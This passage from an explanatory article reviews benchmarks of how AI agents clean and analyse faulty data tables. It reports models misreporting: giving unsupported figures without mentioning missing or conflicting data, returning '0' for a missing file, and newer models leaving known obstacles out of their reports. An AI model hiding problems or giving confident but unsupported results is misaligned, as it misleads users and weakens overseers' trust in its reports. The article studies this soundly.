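| R001 | 5.3 | $18.50 | $3.49 | $18.50 | $3.49 |
| R002 | 8.2 | $25.00 | $3.05 | $25.00 | $3.05 |
| R003 | 7.0 | $28.75 | $4.11 | −$1.00 | −$0.14 |
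| Average | | | $3.55 | | $2.13 |

An agent that averages the damaged column gets $2.13. The third fare cannot be recovered from the table, so the proper repair is to exclude that ride, which gives $3.27. That answer would count as correct, although it is lower than the true average of $3.55 because the excluded ride was the most expensive per mile.

The perturbed table has a second bad value, a drop-off time of "99:99" for ride R002, which doesn't affect the fare per mile. An agent that deletes every row containing a bad value would keep only the first ride and report $3.49. That happens to be closer to the truth than $3.27, but it is based on a single ride. The agent therefore has to find the faults, work out which affect the question, and decide how to repair those.

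### Scores with and without code

Gu and colleagues tested nine models in two set-ups. In one, the model read the table as text and reasoned to an answer without running code. In the other, it also had a Python shell and up to five steps. In both, the prompt described all five kinds of fault and told the model to correct flawed values where the existing data allowed, with the further instruction "If data is irrecoverable or suspect, discard the row." The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models, two from OpenAI and one from Google.

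| Model | Clean | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Contradictory fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no code | 83.0 | 49.1 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 73.6 | 32.1 |
| o4-mini, code | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no code | 71.7 | 50.9 | 56.6 | 47.9 | 56.6 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1, no code | 17.0 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 28.3 | 12.5 |
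| GPT-4.1, code | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |

Using code, o4-mini answered all 53 questions correctly on clean tables. It could therefore interpret the questions and do the calculations, so its errors on the other tables come from the faults planted in them. It answered about half the questions correctly when data were missing and 41.1% when fields contradicted each other, even though the prompt included warnings about both.

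Code helped most with arithmetic. It raised GPT-4.1's score by 81 points on clean tables, but by only 18 on tables with contradictory fields. With code, o4-mini scored almost the same on missing data and slightly lower on bad values. Each figure rests on about 50 tables, so one table changes a score by about two points and small gaps mean little.

Without code, models tended to work through a table row by row, and their scores fell close to zero by 16,000 tokens. With code, scores stayed about level as tables grew. But both set-ups put the whole table into the prompt, so even a model with code could read every row. A table of 8,000 tokens and ten columns has a few hundred rows at most. A state voter file is far too large to include in full, so an agent working on one reads only the rows it prints. It will find a fault in the other rows only if its code searches for that kind of fault.

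### Dropping a row or recovering a value

Leaving formatting aside, 105 of the faulty tables needed rows dropped, and 102 needed the right value derived from other cells. Neither repair was consistently easier without code, but with code all four models that Gu and colleagues compared did better at dropping rows than at deriving values. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, got 66.7% of the dropping cases right and 31.4% of the deriving cases. The figures were 67.6% and 44.8% for o4-mini, and 62.4% and 56.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were nearly equal for o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, at 37.3% and 35.6%.

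This is probably because dropping rows takes one standard command that works on any table once the bad cells are blank, while deriving a value requires a rule specific to the table. The agent has to identify how other columns determine the damaged one, check that this rule holds in the undamaged rows, and apply it only to the damaged cells.

Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. If a row gives 81 kg, 1.80 m and an index of 30.9, each number looks ordinary, and only the formula reveals a contradiction, because 81 ÷ 1.80² is 25.0. The index could be wrong, or it could be right and the weight should be 100 kg. A blank index would be easier to deal with, since the agent could calculate it.

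GPT-4.1 failed in this way on a question about the average age of Olympic gold medallists. It managed the harder part, finding three ages of −1, but then replaced each with the athlete's average age at their other gold medals. The correct ages were in other rows for the same athletes at the same Games. Averaging would give an athlete who won at 22 and again at 26 an age of 24, which is wrong for both Games.

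Dropping rows that could have been repaired can also bias an average, as with the 100 missing wages.

### How running code can hide a fault

A model that writes a script to process a table may never look at the rows, so it can miss the −1 that it would have come across by reading them. Gu and colleagues observed that code let models apply generic cleaning routines without identifying what, if anything, was wrong with the table.

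Gemini 2.5 Pro removed valid data from a table that had no faults. The task was to calculate an object's average speed between consecutive timestamps. The model wrote a single script that turned unreadable values into blanks, dropped the blanks, and removed "outliers" using a textbook rule that discards values far outside the middle half of the data. Its plan included no check for placeholders like 9999, on the assumption that the outlier rule would catch them. The rule discarded genuine speeds, and the script returned the wrong answer, 3.694. The script also contained lines to count and print how many rows it dropped for blanks and duplicates, but they were commented out and never ran.

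The outlier rule can also miss wrong values such as −1. Converting the column to numbers leaves −1 in place because it is a valid number, and in a column of small values it is not extreme enough for the rule to remove.

In *AgentGym2*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that deleted too much data. The task, one of 57 data-analysis tasks with uncleaned files in their benchmark, required the agent to follow the cleaning notes of a project on doctors and life expectancy. According to the notes, some countries had been filtered out because their number of doctors was missing or could not be inferred. Xi and colleagues read this as an instruction to investigate the gaps before removing anything. The number of doctors can sometimes be calculated, for instance from a country's population and its doctors per 10,000 people. The agent instead deleted every row where the number of doctors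 was missing.

The code ran without an error and reported 394 remaining rows from 122 countries, with no empty cells in the doctors column. The count of empty cells had to be zero, because the agent had just deleted every row with an empty cell in that column, so it only looked like a successful check. The same output contained a real warning, because another table the script had built had no rows. The agent's final answer was wrong.

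Such failures were common in the data-analysis tasks of *AgentGym2*. The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both from 2025), solved about 39% and 40% of the tasks, and more runs failed during cleaning than during the analysis that followed.

Correct code does not guarantee a correct answer either. In one RADAR run, o4-mini was asked for the average number of nurses employed in certain states. According to Gu and colleagues, its script computed the right figure, 52,786. The model then redid the calculation in its own reasoning and submitted 51,738, an error that reviewing the script alone would not have revealed.

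### Can there be only one correct repair?

Analysts often disagree about how to clean a table, but the scoring accepts only one answer. A statistician might estimate a missing taxi fare from the length of the ride and get no credit. Some low scores could therefore reflect reasonable choices that differ from the official answer.

Gu and colleagues reply that they designed each task to have one objectively correct action. They concede that this leaves out cases with several plausible corrections, and note that their method could accept more than one recovered table. The prompt also partly supports them, because the models were instructed to discard a row when the existing data could not supply the value. In the examples they print, the official answer is clearly better. An athlete has only one age at a given Games, and a question about average speed is no reason to discard the fast movements.

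A later paper, *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), provides a partial test. Paid students reviewed 154 of the 260 faulty tables. For each table, two students independently decided which values to correct and which rows to drop, and one of the researchers settled disagreements. Three models then used code to answer the questions on the repaired tables, and their answers matched the official ones 93% to 98% of the time. So people working from the table alone mostly arrived at the repair that Gu and colleagues intended.

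The test covers only part of the collection, and the students could check their results against the official answer, which may have steered them towards it. In 13 of the 154 tables, they found no error that affected the question, so a few of the planted faults may be harmless or impossible to see.

A more serious limitation for administrative data is that the score depends only on the final answer. An agent that drops the third taxi ride and reports $3.27 gets full marks whether or not it mentions that a fare was unusable. An agent that fills in the fare gets none, even if it explains how. The scores therefore measure how often agents get the wrong number, but not how often the error was silent. They also don't cover faults that no cleaning can repair, where the right response is to decline to give a figure.

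### Runs from 2026

The original test used models from early 2025, which are long out of date. In August and September 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran five newer models on all 313 tables. With code, they scored between 32.6% (MiniMax-M2.5) and 59.7% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), and GPT-5 Mini scored 56.9%. In 2025, o4-mini's six scores averaged 68%. On this evidence, cheap models have not improved at the task. But o4-mini ran at its highest reasoning effort, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran with its reasoning switched off. None of the five is among the strongest models of 2026, so the results don't show how well those would do.

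The new runs show more clearly where the models have difficulty. Zhang and colleagues gave three models the 154 reviewed tables in three forms: with the planted faults left in, with a marker around every faulty value that mattered, and with the repairs already made. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with code.

| Model | Faults as planted | Faults marked | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
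| Qwen Plus | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

Pointing out the faults added only 8 to 11 points, and these gains were statistically uncertain. Repairing the faults added another 39 to 59. An agent that lists every bad cell in a file may therefore still handle those cells wrongly. The marker may also have caused some trouble, because it turned numbers into text that the code had to clean up, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

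Finding the faults was also unreliable. When GPT-5 Mini inspected tables without code, it found all the relevant faulty rows 61% of the time if they were near the end of the table and 44% of the time if they were near the beginning, even though row order was irrelevant to the question. With code, the difference shrank to about three percentage points, which could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues used this in a remedy. A model inspects five shuffled copies of the table and pools the suspected faults. An agent then checks each one and follows written rules on when to correct a value, drop a row or leave it alone. This raised the five models' scores by 4 to 19 points, and the best reached 67.7%. The inspections also produced false alarms. Qwen Plus flagged at least one row in 10 of the 13 tables where the students had found nothing relevant, so the agent's check of each suspected fault matters.

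*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern when it planted faults in the replies that agents received from external tools. All five agents did worst when the reply contained stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data and no error code. The best agent handled 29 of these 40 cases and 76 of the other 80. When asked for India's current population, three of the five agents gave the 2011 census figure, even though the tool's reply included the year.

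All the tables in RADAR come from public sources, which could make them easier to repair than a private file, because a model may know an Olympic champion's age or a film's budget without working it out from other rows. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) checked for this in other cleaning benchmarks by replacing familiar names with invented ones and adding new records. It found no sign that the models it tested had memorised rows of the benchmarks, but warns that scores on familiar subjects may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Almost every person in a benefit file is unfamiliar to the model, so any missing value has to come from the file itself or another record of the same person.

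## Questions the data cannot answer

Every damaged table in RADAR has one correct answer after the proper repair, but some real tables lack the data needed for any answer. If a benefit office has lost its wage file, cleaning the remaining data will not show what its recipients earn, and an agent should decline to give a figure or ask for the file.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, tested whether eight language models recognise when data cannot answer a question. They took 483 questions about spreadsheets and CSV files from two existing benchmarks, AIDABench-QA and DABench, and altered the files to make 2,340 new tasks. In 1,205 refusal tasks, the alteration removes or contradicts evidence that the question depends on, so the model should decline or ask for clarification. In the other 1,135 tasks, called rearrangement tasks, the file holds the same evidence in a different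 form, sometimes with irrelevant material added, and the answer should stay the same. Each model worked as an agent that could run Python and shell commands.

### Seven ways to make a question unanswerable

Shi and colleagues describe an analysis as a chain of steps. At step *k*, *F*ₖ is 1 if the data for that step are accurate, sufficient and consistent, and 0 otherwise. *R*ₖ is 1 if the model moves correctly from those data to the next step, and 0 otherwise. The model can reach the correct answer only if every *F*ₖ and every *R*ₖ is 1. A refusal task sets at least one *F*ₖ to 0, so the model cannot reach the correct answer however well it reasons. A rearrangement task leaves every *F*ₖ at 1 and tests whether the model still gets every step right.

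There are seven alterations that break the evidence.

| Alteration | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing column | 396 | Staff evaluations without the "Total Score" column |
| Missing values | 282 | A blank where one supplier's transaction amount stood |
| Missing file | 32 | One of two lists of people that the question compares |
| Missing evidence for a later step | 121 | Completed tasks per site, without the target number needed to compute a completion rate |
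| Missing structure | 18 | Ten monthly sheets merged into one, with no month column |
| Conflicting values | 148 | Two different quantities for the same product and barcode range |
| Conflicting headers | 208 | Two different columns that are both headed "Total Score" |

In the missing-column example, the task was to calculate the mean total score and the proportion of high performers. Google's Gemini found four "Dimension Score" columns with the same five-point ceiling, averaged them, and treated the result as the total. It reported a mean of 3.16 and classed 16% as high performers. In the intact workbook, the mean is at least 3.93 and at least 58% are high performers.

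The conflicting values come from a ledger of range hoods. One hood model has a launch quantity of 43. Shi and colleagues added a second row for it, identical except for a quantity of 25. The total is 1,151 if the first row is right and 1,133 if the second is. Claude Sonnet 5 added up the whole column and reported 1,176, which is wrong either way.

Language models made the alterations and checked that the answer could not be found another way. Ten experts then reviewed the tasks and voted on whether they were valid. Shi and colleagues kept the tasks for which at least 90% of the votes were "valid", about 86% of the candidates.

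### Few refusals

A reply to a refusal task earns 1 point if the model declines or asks for clarification, gives the right reason and offers no concrete result. It earns 0.5 if the model mentions the problem but still gives a speculative or substitute answer. An answer that doesn't mention the problem, a refusal for the wrong reason and an empty reply all earn 0. The refusal score is the average of these points.

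The rearrangement test uses only questions that the model answered correctly on the original file. It measures the breakage rate, which is the share of altered versions of those questions that the model gets wrong. If a model solved 100 original questions, each with three altered versions, and failed 27 of the 300 altered versions, its breakage rate would be 9%. The table gives both results as percentages, averaged over the two source benchmarks.

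| Model | Refusal score (higher is better) | Breakage rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.21 | 13.23 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.92 | 11.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.58 | 9.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.16 | 13.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.10 | 10.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.50 | 36.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.98 | 12.04 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6.04 | 16.79 |

GPT-5.5 had the best refusal score, about a quarter, which includes half-points for partial refusals. It refused outright on 13% of the AIDABench-QA tasks and 20% of the DABench tasks. Even if partial refusals earned full points, its score would be only about 32%.

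None of the refusal tasks has an answer, so the refusal score does not penalise a model that also declines questions it could have answered. The breakage rate partly penalises this, because if a model solves a question on the original file and then refuses it on a rearranged one, the refusal counts as an error. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest breakage rate, at 9.10%. Some of that breakage may be variation between runs, since a model can answer the same unchanged question correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

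### Conflicting evidence

The models earned 16.49% of the available points on tasks with missing evidence and 0.46% on tasks with conflicting evidence. The eight models each replied to the 356 tasks with conflicting evidence, giving 2,848 replies, so 0.46% is about 13 points. No model scored above 1.54% on these tasks.

The likely reason is that missing evidence often produces an error message, while conflicting evidence does not. Code that selects a deleted column in pandas stops with an error, and a missing file is visibly absent from the folder. But when two columns share a header, pandas adds ".1" to the second name and continues, and when two rows contradict each other, a sum includes both.

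A model can also notice a conflict and carry on. Given the workbook with two "Total Score" columns, GPT-5.5 compared them and found that they differed in 399 rows. It then used the column without the ".1" suffix because, it said, that column was explicitly named "Total Score", although both columns have exactly that name in the workbook. It reported 58.48% high performers and did not mention that the other column gives 69.79%.

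Shi and colleagues examined the 3,695 AIDABench-QA replies that earned no points and found that 74.8% gave an unsupported answer without mentioning the problem. These silent failures made up about 61% of all replies to those tasks. In the other failures, the model noticed that the evidence was insufficient but answered anyway, exhausted its analysis, or returned something empty or unusable.

These results lack a human comparison. The ten experts saw a record of each alteration before they voted on it, so their votes don't show how many conflicts an analyst would spot in an unfamiliar file. The extra row in the range-hood ledger could pass for a second delivery, and many people would have included it.

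Conflicts of this kind are common in administrative data. Two offices can hold different birth dates for one person, and linking their files puts both dates in the same table. A false match can also create conflicts by combining two people's details as if they belonged to one person.

### Rows that are not observations

Of the twelve harmless changes, shuffling rows or columns and renaming a header with a synonym did comparatively little damage. Code that refers to columns by name gives the same result whatever order the columns are in. Splitting or merging the sheets of an Excel workbook was the second most damaging change for seven of the eight models.

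Adding rows that are not observations was the most damaging change for every model. Shi and colleagues appended summary, sample, simulated, check or control records to the end of a table, increasing the number of rows by at most a tenth. Each new row had a marker in one of its columns, so a model that read the markers could exclude these rows and get the original answer.

Suppose the invented benefit file holds 1,000 recipients with mean earnings of $20,000, plus an added row marked "total" with the sum, $20 million. Averaging all 1,001 rows gives $39,960.

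Such rows probably do so much harm because a calculation includes every row unless the code excludes some, whereas an irrelevant extra column does no harm unless the model uses it. The marker is an ordinary text value, so ignoring it raises no error. Shi and colleagues also kept only tasks in which counting the extra rows changes the answer, so a model that failed to exclude them could not be right by luck. The ranking is based on only 64 tasks of this type, 61 of them from AIDABench-QA.

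Real files are often less considerate. Michigan's "statistical adjustment" rows have a label, but nothing except the name gives away a "Tony Test".

### Grading a refusal

An unnamed language model graded the refusals, using the question, the official reason why the task had no answer, and the tested model's final reply. The ten experts checked the tasks but not the grades. A model that declined for a sensible reason other than the official one would have scored zero, so individual scores could be off by some points. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the wide gap between missing and conflicting evidence.

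It is harder to say whether refusing is always right. In the missing-values example, Gemini was asked for the average transaction count and average transaction amount of 21 suppliers, but Shi and colleagues had blanked one supplier's amount. Gemini averaged the remaining 20 amounts and reported $311,100. Under the benchmark's rules it should have declined, but under RADAR's instructions, dropping a row that cannot be repaired is correct.

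The blanked cell originally read "USD 30,000+". Counting it as $30,000 gives an average of about $297,700, so leaving it out raised the average by 4.5%. Most people who asked the question would rather have "$311,100, based on 20 of the 21 suppliers" than no figure. That reply would probably earn half a point on TrustDABench. Gemini's actual reply is harder to defend because it did not mention the missing value.

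The range hoods are a similar case. The most precise answer the ledger supports is "between 1,133 and 1,151, depending on which of two rows is right", and the two totals differ by less than 2%. That answer also contains concrete results, so it is not a full refusal.

But stating an assumption does not make it reasonable. For the workbook whose monthly sheets had been merged, the task was to find which store had the oldest staff in each month. GPT-5.5 identified that the month was missing, grouped employees by the month they were hired instead, and disclosed this. The resulting table ran from July 2017 to October 2025, but the original sheets covered January to October, and the question was not about hiring.

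A workable rule is for the agent to compute the answer under each reading the data allow. If the results are close enough for the purpose, it can report them with a caveat, and if they diverge, it should ask. Depending on which "Total Score" column is used, the mean is 3.93 or 3.96, a difference that will rarely matter, but the share of high performers is 58% or 70%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model released after the eight tested here, describes a similar policy in which the model fills routine gaps, asks when the reply could change the outcome, and otherwise proceeds on sensible assumptions. This policy works only if the model notices that there is something to ask about, and the eight older models almost never asked about conflicting evidence.

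### A column that does not exist

Programmers face a simpler version of the problem. Jamie Twiss of Carrington Labs asked nine versions of ChatGPT and Claude to fix Python code that referred to a column missing from the table. No fix is possible, because the fault lies in the data. According to AI Frontier's *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (2026), a summary of Twiss's article in *IEEE Spectrum*, GPT-4 responded well in all ten trials and GPT-4.1 in nine, while GPT-5 produced a plausible but incorrect solution every time. The older models tended to point out the missing column or add checks to the code, according to hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026).

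Twiss suspects that developers trained newer models on whether users accepted the code. Users may accept a script that runs and reject one that stops with a message about a missing column, which would teach a model to hide the problem. The test can't confirm this because it consists of one task with ten trials per model, and many other things changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

TrustDABench includes no model as old as GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether refusals have become rarer over time. GPT-5.5, a successor to GPT-5, did refuse more often than the other seven models. A missing column was also among the alterations the models handled best.

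### Missing files and newer models

Qwen3.6 27B was asked to count the people who appear on both of two lists, but Shi and colleagues had removed one of the lists. The model detected that the file was missing, wrote code that prints zero in that case, and returned "0", although the true count was 30. Anyone reading that reply would conclude that the lists had nobody in common.

Shi and colleagues' TrustDABench does not cover the models that led the field by November 2026. On an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62, Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 59, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). These four models may well refuse more often than GPT-5.5.

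OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a headline from The New Stack that Astra is "twice as likely" to hide coding failures, but points out that the headline omits what Astra is being compared with.

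These omissions differ from most of the failures in TrustDABench. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's summary that the models were more likely to leave out "known obstacles". A model that overlooks a second row for the same product needs to check the data more carefully, whereas one that finds a file missing and leaves this out of its report needs only to report what it found.

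Instructions seem to help with both. OpenAI added some to Codex, its coding agent, and says they substantially reduce the omissions. Shi and colleagues found that prompts warning of possible faults in the data significantly raised refusal scores, especially for the stronger models, but that the scores remained low. They don't say how large the gain was.

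## Data problems that the instructions do not mention

The models in TrustDABench declined more often when the prompt warned them that the data might be faulty. People who give an agent a file seldom include such a warning, usually because they don't know about the fault. If the agent says nothing, it may be unable to recognise the fault, or it may be able to but not be looking for it. Chen and Arifuzzaman (2026), in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, built DiscRun-Bench to separate these explanations. They conclude that silent failure is "substantially an elicitation problem", meaning that agents would report many more faults if asked.

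### The same data with and without a hint

DiscRun-Bench has ten families of tasks, each built on its own data. Two use administrative data: the loan registry of the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the US government backed loans to small businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Chicago's food inspections. The others cover subjects such as river flow, climate, share prices and online sales. The agent starts from raw files and has to produce a table ready for analysis and some written answers.

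Each family has three or four prompts for the same data, and there are 33 prompts across all families. In each family, one prompt describes the task without hinting at any problem, and the others include hints. In some families, each hint names a different problem. In others, the hints vary in how much they reveal and in how the agent should respond, for example by stopping at an error or by skipping the bad part and reporting it.

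Comparing prompts with and without a hint about a data problem separates noticing the problem from handling it. An agent that handles the problem only with the hint had the skill but failed to notice the problem. If it fails both times, the hint was not enough.

For each prompt, let *C* be the problems in the data that an agent could report, *H* the ones the prompt names, *T* the ones the agent must report to pass, and *A* the ones it does report. Chen and Arifuzzaman compute two rates:

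- discovery rate = |*A* ∩ (*C* ∖ *H*)| ÷ |*C* ∖ *H*|, the share of unnamed problems that the agent reports
- target rate = |*A* ∩ *T*| ÷ |*T*|, the share of required problems that it reports

Suppose a file has two problems, and the prompt names only the first, which is also the only one the agent is required to report. If the agent reports that problem but misses the other, its target rate is 1 and its discovery rate is 0.

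Chen and Arifuzzaman measure what a hint adds by subtracting the discovery rate without a hint from the target rate with one. This difference can be misleading for a single pair of prompts. Suppose a file has two problems and the agent finds only the easy one without help, so its discovery rate is 0.5. A hint about the easy problem then gives a target rate of 1, and the difference of 0.5 looks like a benefit even though the hint changed nothing. Averaging over hints for every problem in the file makes the comparison fairer.

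### Correct values and stated caveats

The scoring program compares the agent's values with the ground truth and searches the agent's written answers for keywords that indicate a caveat about each problem. A run passes if the values are correct and the required caveats are present, and it counts as partial if only one of these holds. Runs that contain invented rows or a silent error, or whose submission lacks a required field, get separate labels.

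Under a single score, an agent that computed the right values but left out a caveat could get the same mark as one that stated the caveat but got the values wrong. The first agent needs to add a sentence, while the second needs to correct its code.

Chen and Arifuzzaman illustrate silent failure with a file on the S&P 500, a share index of about 500 large American companies. The task is to compute the index's monthly returns. Each row has a date and a single piece of text listing all the member companies' ticker symbols, separated by commas. An agent that wrongly expects one column per company may fail in two ways. It may keep rewriting its code until it runs out of attempts, in which case the user gets no table and knows that something went wrong. Or its code may take only the first symbol in each row, in which case the user gets a normal-looking table that covers one company instead of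 the whole index.

Survivorship bias is another such problem, and it arises when an analyst looks only at companies that are still in the index today. In an invented example, 490 of 500 companies gain 10% and the other ten go bankrupt and lose everything. The true average return is 7.8%, but the survivors' average is 10%. The code can read every symbol correctly and still give the wrong figure, so inspecting the layout would not reveal the error.

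### The loan registry

In the loan task, the agent can drop one of its sources without saying so and can present partial results as if they were complete. It should report both problems. It also has to decide which entries belong to the same borrower, which is record linkage again.

A hypothetical registry lists 1,000 loans worth $50 million to 800 businesses, 200 of which borrowed twice, so the average business borrowed $62,500. If different spellings make 50 of the repeat borrowers look like two businesses each, the count rises to 850 and the average falls to about $58,800. If the code also skips a file with $5 million of the loans, the total is a tenth too low, yet neither error would make the output look odd.

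Without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 19 rounds exploring rules for deciding which entries referred to the same borrower, and ended with a partial result and a score of 0.56 out of 1. With two of the three hinted prompts, it passed with all values correct, after 11 and 16 rounds. Chen and Arifuzzaman infer that a hint helps by directing attention to a problem and by reducing the number of approaches the agent tries. A score for caveats does not measure the second effect, so it is easy to miss.

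The matching rule Sonnet settled on is not reported, so it may have improved because it found a better rule or only because it stopped searching sooner. Another result weakens the case for hints. Sonnet also passed the loan task when the whole instruction was "clean and prepare this data for analysis", which contains no hint. So did Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model. But when Haiku got the more specific prompt without a hint, its result fell into the category for invented rows and silent errors. Each outcome comes from a single run, so some could be due to luck.

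### What hints did for four models

Chen and Arifuzzaman ran four models on all ten families. The table gives the number of passes for prompts that described the specific task.

| Model | No hint (of 10) | Hint (of 23) | Hint and documentation (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 16 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

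Chen and Arifuzzaman write that Sonnet's pass rate with hints, 70%, was well above its rate without them on the matching tasks. Their results don't support this, because Sonnet also passed seven times in ten without hints. Weighting each family by its number of hinted prompts makes no difference. Equal rates don't prove that hints were useless, since the two kinds of prompt have different requirements for a pass. But the clear benefit on the loan registry was not typical.

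It is hard to tell whether the two weakest models noticed data problems, because they seldom produced a valid submission. GPT-4o-mini worked for 19 rounds on average, but about 65% of its submissions on prompts with hints were invalid. Flash-Lite stopped after fewer than three rounds.

Whether the agents noticed a problem depended heavily on what kind it was. Sonnet reported the need for a unit conversion in all 19 runs that required one, and Haiku in 18 of 19. When a dataset's documentation described a different format from the one in the file, Sonnet missed the mismatch in 18 of 19 runs and Haiku in all 18. This mismatch occurs in only one family, the river-flow data, but it is worrying for administrative data, where offices change their coding systems and leave old manuals in the folder.

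### When more documentation hurt

The benchmark gives the agent one of three levels of information. At the first, the agent gets only the raw files and the generic instruction to clean and prepare them. At the second, it gets a prompt for the specific task. At the third, it gets the same prompt plus the dataset's notes, format descriptions and code lists. Chen and Arifuzzaman ran five of the no-hint tasks at all three levels, with these results for the two stronger models.

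| Task | Sonnet: generic prompt | Sonnet: task prompt | Sonnet: task prompt and documentation | Haiku: generic prompt | Haiku: task prompt | Haiku: task prompt and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate records | Invented or silently wrong | Pass | Pass | Invented or silently wrong | Pass | Pass |
| Loan registry | Pass | Partial | Pass | Pass | Invented or silently wrong | Invalid |
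| Food inspections | Partial | Invalid | Pass | Partial | Partial | Invalid |
| World Bank and Gapminder data | Invalid | Pass | Invalid | Invalid | Pass | Partial |
| Online sales | Partial | Partial | Pass | Pass | Partial | Partial |

Documentation usually helped Sonnet when the prompt gave no hint. Across the seven tasks it ran both with and without documentation, its passes rose from four without it to six with it. When the prompt gave a hint, its passes fell from 16 without documentation to 13 with it.

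The documentation was most clearly harmful in the task that combines development statistics from the World Bank and Gapminder, an organisation that compiles global data. Sonnet passed this task without the documentation, but when given it, the agent used up its permitted rounds during the merge and never made a valid submission. Reading more files uses up rounds and fills the context, the text a model can take into account at once.

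Sonnet's recovery on the food inspections is less impressive than it looks, because Sonnet had already stated the required caveat in its failed run. The scoring program rejected that submission because it had an extra layer of formatting. The submission still scored only 0.06 after Chen and Arifuzzaman removed the layer.

GPT-4o-mini went wrong on the same inspections. When given the documentation, it repeated the document's terms in its explanation, but its code did not follow the policy described there. This matters for the rest of the benchmark because a reader of the explanation would have thought that the agent had applied the rule.

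*InquiTree* (2026) found a related effect in simulated research projects, where agents occasionally received a plausible but false experimental result. Many models distinguished false results from real ones only about as well as chance, and they could do even worse mid-project than when they saw the results out of context. This may be because a model with a detailed background story interprets each new result to fit that story.

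The kind of documentation probably matters too. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on reusing neuroscience datasets and found that they often assumed what a variable meant, sometimes from a confusing name, without checking the raw data or the original code. It recommends publishing working analysis code with the data. For a benefit file, that would be the script that produced last year's official figures. An agent could run that script and see which codes it excludes, whereas a manual may describe rules that the office no longer follows.

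### Plan, run, verify, resolve

Chen and Arifuzzaman then tested whether a fixed procedure could get Haiku to report problems without any hint about the particular dataset. They call the procedure PRVR, after its four stages.

1. **Plan.** The model reads the task once and writes down the goals, the files it may need and the topics its answer should cover.
2. **Run.** The agent does the work as before, with the plan added to its instructions. It may override the plan if the data contradict it.
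3. **Verify.** A language model reviews the submitted answer, and a separate program checks the format of each file. If the format check fails, the answer fails whatever the model thinks.
4. **Resolve.** The procedure sends the agent back to the second stage with corrections, or stops and flags the case for a person.

Chen and Arifuzzaman compared Haiku with and without the procedure on 39 combinations of prompt and information level, and ran each combination three times. The procedure receives no more information about a dataset than the ordinary agent does. They used Sonnet without the procedure as a reference.

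| Measure | Haiku | Haiku with PRVR | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant problems reported | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mean score | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Share of runs that passed | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

With the procedure, Haiku's score rose by about 25%, and it began stating caveats more often than Sonnet. At list prices, this set-up costs about a quarter as much as Sonnet per task. It earned more partial credit than Sonnet, but Sonnet still passed slightly more often.

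Caveats rose about as much for problems the prompt left out as for those it usually named. Haiku's discovery rate, which covers the problems left out, rose from 0.57 to 0.74, and its target rate, which covers the others, rose from 0.76 to 0.93. Only the discovery rate is relevant to a user who doesn't know what is wrong with a file. Even with the procedure, Haiku failed to mention about a quarter of the problems the prompt left out.

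The gain in the mean score came from these sources:

| Source | Change in score | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Planning improved the first attempt | +0.103 | 57% |
| The procedure accepted answers with an extra layer of formatting | +0.087 | 48% |
| Self-critique led to a successful retry | +0.011 | 6% |
| Results that got worse | −0.019 | −10% |

Without the procedure, Haiku failed 22 of 147 runs because it wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting. A line of code that accepts the extra layer fixes this. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from correcting a formatting error, which is unrelated to noticing problems in data.

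Planning's share is also less certain than the table suggests. Chen and Arifuzzaman could re-score only about 30% of the runs that failed in this way, and they put the formatting repair's share at between 14% and 71%. If the other two entries are right, planning accounts for between a third and nine-tenths of the gain. They estimated these shares by reading transcripts and did not run the procedure without the planning stage.

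Self-critique contributed little, probably because the reviewing model reads the submitted answer and the result of the format check but doesn't query the data. If the agent skipped a file but its answer says that the table covers all borrowers, the reviewer can't tell from the answer that a file is missing. Some of the runs that got worse fit this explanation, since the agent ignored a constraint named in the plan and the review didn't catch it. Chen and Arifuzzaman propose having the reviewer run small tests on the output files.

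### Had the agents simply not been asked?

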